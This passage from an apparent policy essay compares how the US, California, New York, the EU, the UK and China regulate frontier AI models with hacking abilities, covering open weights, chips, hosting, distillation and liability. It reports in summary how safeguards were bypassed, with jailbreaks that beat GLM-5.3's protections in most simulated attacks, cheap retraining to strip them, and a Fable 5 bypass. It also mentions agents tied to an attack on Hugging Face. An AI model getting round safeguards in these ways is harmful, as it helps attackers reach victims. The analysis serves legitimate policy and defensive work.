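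New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and made the law resemble California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, which is less time than California allows. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

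The federal government has opposed laws like these. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation (Federal Register, 2025). The order suggests grounds for these challenges, including that the laws interfere with trade between states. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the duties California imposes continue unless a court or Congress ends them.

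### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also add a model trained with fewer operations if its abilities are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

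A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. The developer may then argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. If the model stays on the list, the developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

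The details are mostly in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's binding duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. Its description of this risk includes models that make sophisticated attacks much easier for beginners and models that greatly increase the damage experts can do, for instance by finding flaws or writing exploits automatically. The description is much broader than California's definition because the model doesn't have to act alone. It also covers skilled attackers, whom most companies' own frameworks generally don't discuss.

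A signatory sets its own risk levels, adds a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By the time the model goes on the market, the company must normally send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its reasoning. It also needs independent evaluators unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

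Until August 2026 the Commission could do little to a developer that ignored these rules. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, test a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that does not comply.

This power is stronger than any in California and has a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's letter, but it works mainly after release. A company can submit its report the day it starts selling a model, and the AI Office would then need time to read the report, run its own tests and build a case. If attackers could use a model's capability within hours, the main protection is still the company's own decision about release.

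The Act exempts developers that publish their weights under a free and open licence from some of the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. A licence that bans commercial use or charges large companies would probably not qualify. The publisher of a highly capable open-weight model in Europe therefore has the same legal duties to test it and reduce its risks as Anthropic or OpenAI, but it may not be possible to enforce those duties once people have downloaded the weights.

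### The United Kingdom

The UK tests frontier models but does not require developers to get permission before releasing them. The government set up AISI in 2023 but gave it no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release. Developers of closed models give AISI early access by agreement, and it can test open-weight models without the developer's consent. Ministers said in July 2024 that they would seek binding requirements for the most powerful models but then repeatedly postponed the legislation.

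AISI has been influential anyway because it is good at testing, as its work on Fable 5 and Kimi K3 showed. Developers have a reason to cooperate, since AISI's skilled testers can find problems before criminals do. But AISI can't do anything about a developer that stops cooperating or releases a model before the tests are finished.

British criminal law could in theory reach further. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into a computer, or to supply a program believing it is likely to help someone do so. A prosecutor might use this against someone who sold criminals a model specially trained for hacking. It would be much harder to use against the developer of a general-purpose model that most people use lawfully.

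### One release under each regime

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model can write browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The company plans to give it to 40 vetted partners, some of them European, on 1 February 2027, and to sell a hosted version with safeguards to the public on 1 March. It has signed both the accord and the EU code, and the rules don't change before the public release.

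If the company joined the American scheme and offered the full 30 days, the NSA would get access on 2 January. Several other duties would apply from 1 February rather than 1 March. California treats giving a model to outsiders as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, but the 40 partners want to use the model on their own software. Supplying it to European partners would probably count as putting it on the EU market, even if they paid nothing.

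The company would risk a fine of up to $600 million in the EU for breaking the rules, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A company that used the model only for its own research would avoid most of the duties on release. California would still expect summaries of the internal risks, and the accord's controls would still apply.

The last three rows show what would happen if Congress had passed each bill and all its provisions were in force.

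| Regime | What the company must do | Who can stop the release | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | Nothing, but it may offer the NSA up to 30 days' access and help officials choose partners | Nobody under the order, though Commerce could try another export letter | No |
| US accord | Have internal controls, an external auditor and board oversight | The company itself | No, only "morally" |
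| California | Follow its published framework and release a risk report by 1 February | Nobody | Yes |
| New York | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | Nobody | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU | Notify the Commission during or soon after training, assess cyber offence and send a report by 1 February | The company must hold the model back if it finds the risk unacceptable. The Commission can restrict or withdraw it later | Yes, although signing the code is optional |
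| UK | Nothing, but it may let AISI test the model | Nobody | No |
| MONITOR | Pass independent tests and get approval | The federal regulator, by withholding approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI | Let government evaluators test the model before internal use and release, and meet federal standards | The Commerce Secretary | Proposed |
| FRONTIER | Undergo independent verification, without binding federal safety standards | The federal government, if it considers the model dangerous | Proposed |

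## Can any rule reach weights that anyone can download?

No rule can recall a model's weights after a developer has published them, and American export law largely exempts published technology. Governments can still influence which models developers publish next and how easily people can rent the computers needed to run them. These controls would slow ordinary criminals more than well-funded groups, and most would work much better with China's cooperation. China has begun to consider limits on its own open-weight models, partly to keep its best technology at home.

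### A model that nobody can withdraw

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Mythos Preview had scored 57% on the US government's own version of that test. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. Open-weight models had been furthest behind in exploit writing in July, but by September they had roughly reached the level that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

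Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work, but anyone who downloads the weights can run it without those systems. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past the remaining safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, but the difference still matters to an attacker. Retraining the model to remove its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China.

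Anthropic could block Amazon's bypass for every user of Fable 5, but Z.ai can't repair copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines.

### What American law says about published technology

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, which are things that people need and a government can control, such as scarce chips. Published weights are a poor chokepoint.

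Under US export rules, software or technology counts as published once the public can get it and share it without restriction. Posting it on an open website is enough, and the licensing rules then generally no longer apply. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country, but it did not cover open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The government never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

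This exemption gives developers a strange incentive to publish. An American company could need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer, but it would not need one to release the same weights to the whole world. The exemption makes sense for scientific papers, which rarely let a reader do anything dangerous right away. For weights, it means that publication is the least regulated step, even though it is the only one a developer can't reverse.

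Congress could remove the exemption for the most dangerous models, but American law would still bind mainly American developers. The strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese companies, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. A rule about American exports would not stop one of those companies, Z.ai, from uploading weights that people in the United States can download. Just Security warned that shutting down American open-weight development would mostly push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

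### Two earlier attempts to control code

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export encryption only with 40-bit keys, while their American customers could use 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2^88 times as long.

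People who wanted strong encryption got it despite US export rules. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. The rules covered software but not printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe later scanned in a newer version from its printed code.

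The controls had more effect on companies, which had products to sell and could not hide. Many shipped weak encryption to foreign customers for years. Web software kept supporting the weak keys long after the government relaxed the rules in 2000. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to use those keys and then read the traffic.

The courts never fully settled whether such controls were constitutional. In 1999 an appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that source code was protected speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The legal status of AI model weights is even less certain, because people don't read billions of weights the way they read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*,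 recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

Encryption is an imperfect precedent because it mainly protects people, so delaying its spread did little good. Delaying the spread of hacking tools could do much more good. But export controls on encryption failed to contain free software, and that failure is directly relevant to open weights.

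The second attempt targeted hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries, not including China, to coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", hoping to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered programs that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it.

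That know-how includes much of what honest researchers tell each other. When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign software company or a colleague abroad. Companies that test their customers' security would have needed licences for their ordinary tools. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because the rules there were difficult to comply with.

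BIS shelved its proposal. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, helped American negotiators seek changes. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The American rule took effect in March 2022, with a further exception for most legitimate security work. The process took more than eight years, whereas open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in roughly four to seven months.

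The Wassenaar rule gave governments some control over companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware seller, which then had to apply separately for sales outside the EU. But the arrangement has always exempted software in the public domain, so it did not cover free hacking tools. Any new control on hacking models would probably also reach commercial sellers more easily than free downloads. It should exempt defensive work from the beginning.

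### Anthropic's three proposals

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In a post setting out Anthropic's position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous abilities as a public good.

Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian state would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether it published the weights would make no difference. He was also worried about misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Open weights might make this more likely, but a ban on their use by American businesses would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He proposed three other measures:

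- stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling
- deter industrial-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release

Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that a rich company can more easily afford mandatory testing than a small open-source team can. The firm approved of Amodei's plan to exempt less capable models, but did not think AI companies should set the threshold alone.

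All three measures would help Anthropic commercially. Restrictions on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and testing would add costs for developers who now publish without it. But Amodei opposed the ban on Chinese models, though it would probably have helped Anthropic most directly. His opponents also have commercial interests. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft and Nvidia were among the 235 companies that signed a letter defending open weights. Microsoft rents out computers that can run open-weight models, and Nvidia sells the chips.

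### Testing before publication

Testing is the most promising of the three measures for hacking because it happens before the weights are released, which can't be undone. Testers would have to remove the safeguards first, since users can, and consider what further training could add. Z.ai says that *GLM-5.3* has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2 had reached 24% of the rungs on the US government's version of ExploitBench. Anyone who had approved it in June would also have been approving the base for a model that scored more than twice as high in August. Few people have Z.ai's skill or computing power, so outsiders would rarely manage such a large improvement, but further training can still make a good test result out of date.

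Governments would also have to decide what happens when a model fails. Özcan and colleagues suggested a tiered approach instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed release. A developer might, for example, host a risky model first and publish the weights once defenders have had time to use it, or publish only a less capable version.

The United States seems to have chosen the opposite approach. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the country's voluntary review of frontier models exempts American open-weight models. The government has not published the terms, so its reasons are unclear. If officials have time to examine only some models, they should start with those that nobody can withdraw. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open-weight models in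 the review but calls a ban "a terrible idea". The EU already applies its legal duties to the most capable open-weight models.

Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-designed biological weapons. Agreement on hacking will probably be harder, because governments routinely hack each other and would have to give up some of the advantage they gain from it.

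### Chips and rented computers

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are scarce, physical and traceable by customs officers. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones. But American policy has been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China.

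In November the government moved to close another gap, which let Chinese companies rent the advanced chips they couldn't buy, for example in a Malaysian data centre. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires a licence for most such exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

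This may delay the next Chinese models, though it is too early to tell. It can't affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developers had already published the weights or were about to. Chip controls may also encourage open publication. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Beijing favours open weights partly because China is short of computing power and developers around the world improve open models for free. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States.

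Attackers also need chips to run the model. At one byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up 2,800 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker would need about 20 of them just to hold the model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would need three. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, would reduce these numbers to about ten and two. A state or a successful ransomware gang can buy that many. Most other attackers would have to rent them or pay a company that already runs the model.

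### Hosting services

Companies that run open-weight models for customers are therefore a useful point of control, but governments have largely ignored them. A hosting service can apply the same kinds of controls to Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic applies to Fable 5. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

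A government could require these services to apply the same limits on exploit writing that it expects from developers of equally capable closed models. At present, if Fable 5 refuses a request, the user may be able to get an answer from an open-weight model on an American company's servers. Security testers would need a way to get approval, or the rule would repeat the mistakes of Wassenaar.

A rule on hosts is harder to apply to companies that rent out bare machines, because they normally can't see what a customer is running without searching private data. They can still check who the customer is and respond to reports of attacks. Criminals could also avoid the rule by using a host in a country without one, paying with stolen cards or running a smaller model at home. The rule would work mainly against people with little skill or money, whom developers' gates also slow down most.

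### Distillation

Distilling a hosted model takes a huge number of queries. Hosts ban the practice and look for suspicious patterns of use. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to hide their distillation.

Amodei believes distillation can't give China better models than the United States has, but can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If so, preventing it would give defenders more time with better tools without taking anything away from people who already use open weights.

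Distillation may help less with hacking in particular. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A model that practises this way can learn from whether its attack worked and doesn't need another model's answers. Fable 5's classifiers would also block most exploits a distiller might want to copy. Distillation may still have made Z.ai's earlier models better at coding and reasoning, which would have given this training a better start.

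The law offers limited protection against distillation. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest claim against a distiller, but a contract doesn't bind anyone who never agreed to it, and an American judgment may be hard to enforce in China. The firm also found it odd that the complaint came from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the industry letter accepted that unlawful copying needs "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" but defended distillation as a normal technique. A workable rule would have to target the fake accounts and the scale of the copying, since AI companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

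### Bans on Chinese models

In their November report, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open-weight alternatives.

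Chinese models are already common in American business. According to the report, as covered in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, would take six months. Neither company had paid the developers anything, so spending figures would not show how widely businesses use these models.

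A ban might be reasonable for a power company that worries about hidden behaviour in a model. Sending data to China is much less of a concern, because both companies run their models in the United States. But a ban would not prevent cyberattacks by other people, as Amodei pointed out. It could even help attackers slightly, because other companies would lose access to the Chinese model that Hugging Face's investigators fell back on.

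### Liability

A government could instead make people liable for the harm they cause with open-weight models. This would work best on businesses, which have money and reputations to lose. A company that runs an AI agent on its network would supervise it more carefully if it had to compensate anyone the agent attacked. But ransomware gangs already commit serious crimes, so the threat of a civil lawsuit is unlikely to deter them.

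It is less clear whether the developer should also be liable. Mishcon de Reya found no precedent for holding a company negligent because its open-weight model later enabled a large attack. The House report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a free Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank seeking compensation might sue the attacker, the tool's author or DeepSeek. The attacker is the most clearly at fault but probably the hardest to find, while the tool's author and DeepSeek could reply that most of their users do nothing wrong.

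Developer liability would be fairer if it depended on what the company knew. A company that published a model after its own tests showed the model could write browser exploits would have a weaker defence than one whose model became dangerous only after someone retrained it. But this rule could discourage testing, the most useful precaution, because a company that didn't test could say it didn't know of the danger. The rule would therefore need to come with a duty to test.

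### Have Chinese developers begun to hold back?

Chinese labs have begun to delay releasing weights for safety reasons, but so far only briefly. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while it assessed the model and strengthened its safeguards. A small group of partners got access first, and the company said only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

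Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them almost without restriction. Verification can therefore limit only Z.ai's hosted service. Two weeks gave the partners some time to find flaws, but that is short even compared with Glasswing's head start, and open-source maintainers could have fixed very little in that time. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the British government's hacking tasks.

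Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed for business reasons. ByteDance doesn't publish the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max while publishing most of its other Qwen models. Z.ai's flagship was closed too, until the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded the company that publishing brought fame and trust. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning a model available only through the company's servers.

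The Chinese government may impose stricter limits. In July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss reducing foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was a ban on public release, according to The Wire China (2026). In May the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers register basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and generally not publish those that bear on national security, according to Cheung and Wang. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid publishing weights that people could use to find vulnerabilities, which would probably include those of GLM-5.3.

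On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

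China's draft is nearly the opposite of the American order in June, which cut foreigners off from two hosted models. American law doesn't restrict published weights, while China may start to control new ones and let foreigners use the hosted versions. The Chinese approach makes more sense for limiting misuse, because a host can monitor its users. It would also suit Chinese companies that want to charge for access. The draft did not prevent Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and it can't control any model that is already public.

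Beijing has had little reason to hurry to limit open weights. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights hardly changed the threat to China, because most people lack the computers to run the models at scale and the United States already has stronger ones. That argument applies less well to a criminal with three rented chips. If such criminals start attacking Chinese banks, Beijing may become much more interested in limits. A Chinese rule would do more to slow the spread of hacking skills than anything Washington can do alone.

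### What a restriction would cost

Any limit on open weights would also affect legitimate users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses open-weight models for privileged legal material that can't leave its systems. It also says they are the only reliable way to do some authorised security tests, because commercial models refuse. Vetted access to closed models could make those tests possible, but often wouldn't work for the privileged material, because the data would still go to another company.

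Losing access to all the Chinese models would also be a "big problem for doing research", said Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The industry letter argued that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Amodei was not convinced that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle such questions. Tests could show how dangerous a model is, but whether defenders benefit more than attackers also depends on how quickly defenders fix their software.

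A downloaded model also protects its users from a sudden cut-off like the one in June, but this independence has limits. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, warned that China gives the weights away to sell the products around them, and according to the House report, some new licences require large companies to negotiate separate terms. A hospital that relies on Chinese open-weight models for security can keep the version it has, but if Beijing stops new releases, that version will gradually become less useful against attackers with better models.

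## Who should decide: the developer or the state?

Developers are better at running a gate, because they know their models and can change a safeguard in days. A government is better placed to set minimum standards for every gate, because it can bind all the companies in its territory and doesn't earn money from each release. But the US government also wants hacking tools for itself, and it has made its most important decisions about these models in private. Several proposed designs would split the decision between company and state. Most of these would apply only when a company releases a model, so they would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models that were being tested.

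### Who knows more?

A developer can examine a model throughout its training, before any outsider sees it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI first warned that Astra might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking, then ran more tests and confirmed on 1 September that it had. A government would have needed the company's help to give that warning.

Governments know more about attackers than developers do. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, accepts that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence or its secure computing facilities. That intelligence helps in judging a model's uplift, which depends on what attackers already have. If an intelligence agency knows that a ransomware gang has already bought an exploit for some product, it can tell that stopping a model from writing another would achieve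 little. Stopping the model matters more if the agency knows that a hostile state has tried to write such an exploit and failed.

Such knowledge helps only if it reaches the people who can use it. In June, officials gave Anthropic few details of their concern, although Anthropic was best able to check whether weaker models could do the same thing. If the two sides had shared what they knew, either would probably have made a better decision.

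Developers also know less about their own models than this argument assumes. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed. Outsiders can learn a lot quickly, as AISI showed when it got Fable 5 to answer offensive cyber questions within hours. That is a good reason to give independent testers access, but it doesn't follow that a minister should make the final decision.

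### Who can act in time?

Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks, while it was negotiating with the Commerce Department. Lawmakers are much slower, and most of the SAFE AI bill would take effect 18 months after it passed. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, that length will grow about 14-fold in 18 months, and a law that listed the abilities of today's models would be out of date before it took effect.

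BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* makes the same point about regulators, who can't write rules as fast as new capabilities emerge. The organisation runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but few people would dispute it.

A government can act quickly and change its mind just as quickly. The June letter took effect within hours, partly because officials skipped steps that might have shown the bypass was minor. Trump postponed the executive order on frontier models after David Sacks telephoned him that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official told reporters. According to Lawfare, Sacks passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

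Some decisions are more urgent than others. Someone has to block a new jailbreak within hours or days, and only the model's host can do that. A duty to test each new model with current methods can stay in law for years, because testers can update the tests without changing the law. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let developers run their gates day to day, but not to exempt them from legal duties.

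### Profit, and the competitive moat

A developer usually earns more by releasing a model than by holding it back, but it also has reasons to be careful, since a large attack traced to its product would be expensive and embarrassing. CyberScoop argues that these reasons are not enough, because companies want to limit their own liability and bad publicity, a narrower aim than protecting the country. It also argues that programmes such as Glasswing have filled a gap that the government should have filled.

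Companies do sometimes make large sacrifices. Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview in April. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training by trial, error and reward) on hold because it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model had reached its top hacking tier. OpenAI also paused such training for about two weeks on models meant for customers. But the companies alone decide whether to pause and when to resume.

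In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, the security researcher Niels Provos (2026) worries instead that safety rules can be profitable. A moat, in business, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Provos examines the federal framework that Anthropic has proposed, which would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to undergo outside evaluations and report regularly.

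Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and lobbyists. Provos argues that these costs would protect it from competition if the law imposed them on all its competitors too. A small startup would be exempt, but it would come under the rules around the time it became a serious competitor. The spending test could also catch a company that had not yet sold anything. Anthropic wants to replace the computing threshold with a test of capability as training gets cheaper, so the rules would cover more companies over time.

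The size of the effect depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose compliance costs every covered developer $50 million a year, which is 5% of a $1 billion research budget and 0.25% of a $20 billion one. The larger company would hardly notice, while the smaller one might have to give up a research project. Delay could hurt the smaller company more than the expense, because its model would lose much of its appeal if the leaders released a better one while it was waiting for an evaluation.

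Provos also points to price. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens a customer sends and $4.40 per million the model writes. Fable 5 costs $10 and $50 for the same amounts. Anything that delays or excludes cheaper substitutes protects those higher prices, whether or not anyone at Anthropic intends it.

The moat argument gives a good reason to distrust a company's choice of threshold, but the public may need the rule anyway. A carmaker with excellent brakes would gain from a strict braking standard, and the standard might still save lives. The state could also keep the tests but change who pays for them. Public testers, or evaluators funded by a levy proportional to revenue, would remove much of the fixed cost that worries Provos.

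The case against gating the models at all depends more on Provos's claim that hacking ability has already spread. Provos used an open-source scaffold to reproduce findings like those of Mythos Preview with cheaper models, and guided GLM-5.2 through a complete escape from QEMU, a program that runs one computer inside another. The escape exploited a device that QEMU includes to teach people to write drivers, so it is weaker evidence about well-protected products. Open-weight models were still well behind at writing browser exploits when Provos published the essay in July, but GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap in August, so Provos's claim is more convincing now.

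Provos accepts that the best case for intervention is a model that gives someone of modest means the missing skill for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because punishment would come too late. But a gate works only if access to the model is scarce. Provos would leave general-purpose models unlicensed, protect companies' right to run models they control, and concentrate on measures that stop attacks whatever model the attacker used. In an analysis of 70 breaches, Provos concluded that three such measures could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them:

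- requiring a hardware key to log in
- letting only approved programs run
- blocking outgoing connections unless someone has allowed them

This is good advice, but it can't replace gates in the short run. Provos also cites Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack. Organisations that leave known flaws unfixed won't all redesign their networks in the few months before open-weight models catch up.

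### A government that also attacks

A state doesn't profit from selling models, but it has its own interest in cyberattacks. American intelligence agencies rely on unfixed software flaws to break into foreign computers. When an agency learns of a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who installs the patch. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which leaves Americans exposed to anyone else who finds it.

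The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose public charter dates from 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it, and other agencies say whether they have an interest in it. A board drawn from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments then weighs the flaw's value for spying against the danger to the public. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do. The board tries to agree and votes if it can't. Each year it reviews the flaws it has kept. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has some of the strongest reasons to keep flaws, runs the secretariat.

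Secrets of this kind can leak. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before someone stole its exploit and published it in April 2017. The WannaCry attack used that exploit a month later.

Frontier models make the conflict worse. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models count as covered, and the government may get up to 30 days with a new model before the developer's trusted partners do. An agency could spend that month finding flaws for its own operations. Because the partners might find and patch the same flaws, the agency would then have a reason to want their access delayed. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised a reported plan to give the NSA and the White House's cyber office first access. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used early access this way, but outsiders probably couldn't tell if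 it had.

The process is also too small for the number of flaws that models can find. The government says it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but doesn't say how many it kept secret. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a few weeks, too many for any committee to debate one at a time. Keeping a flaw secret also makes less sense when others have similar models, because a rival is more likely to find it too.

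The government's defenders can reply that the NSA also protects military and classified systems, which run much of the same software as everyone else's. The agency has some of the best specialists in the country, and a review without them would be worse. A board of several agencies also provides a check that private companies lack. Anthropic alone decides how quickly to report the flaws its models find, and in May it had not yet reported hundreds of confirmed serious ones.

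Congress could keep the NSA's expertise and reduce the conflict by giving release decisions to a body with no hacking mission, such as CAISI, and making the NSA an adviser. It could also require officials to report any flaw found during a review to the software's maker by a fixed date, unless the board approves an exception.

A government may have other interests besides offensive hacking. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that an agency with power to approve models would probably punish companies that the administration disliked. That worry is plausible, since Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when the June order arrived. Officials may also want models released too quickly. Trump said the executive order was postponed because he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

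The government is also a customer of the developers. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April, at least two belonged to the federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In August OpenAI offered, in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, to train the bodies that oversee the government's use of AI for national security. Those bodies need the expertise, but a company that hopes to sell to the agencies they oversee has a conflict of interest in training them.

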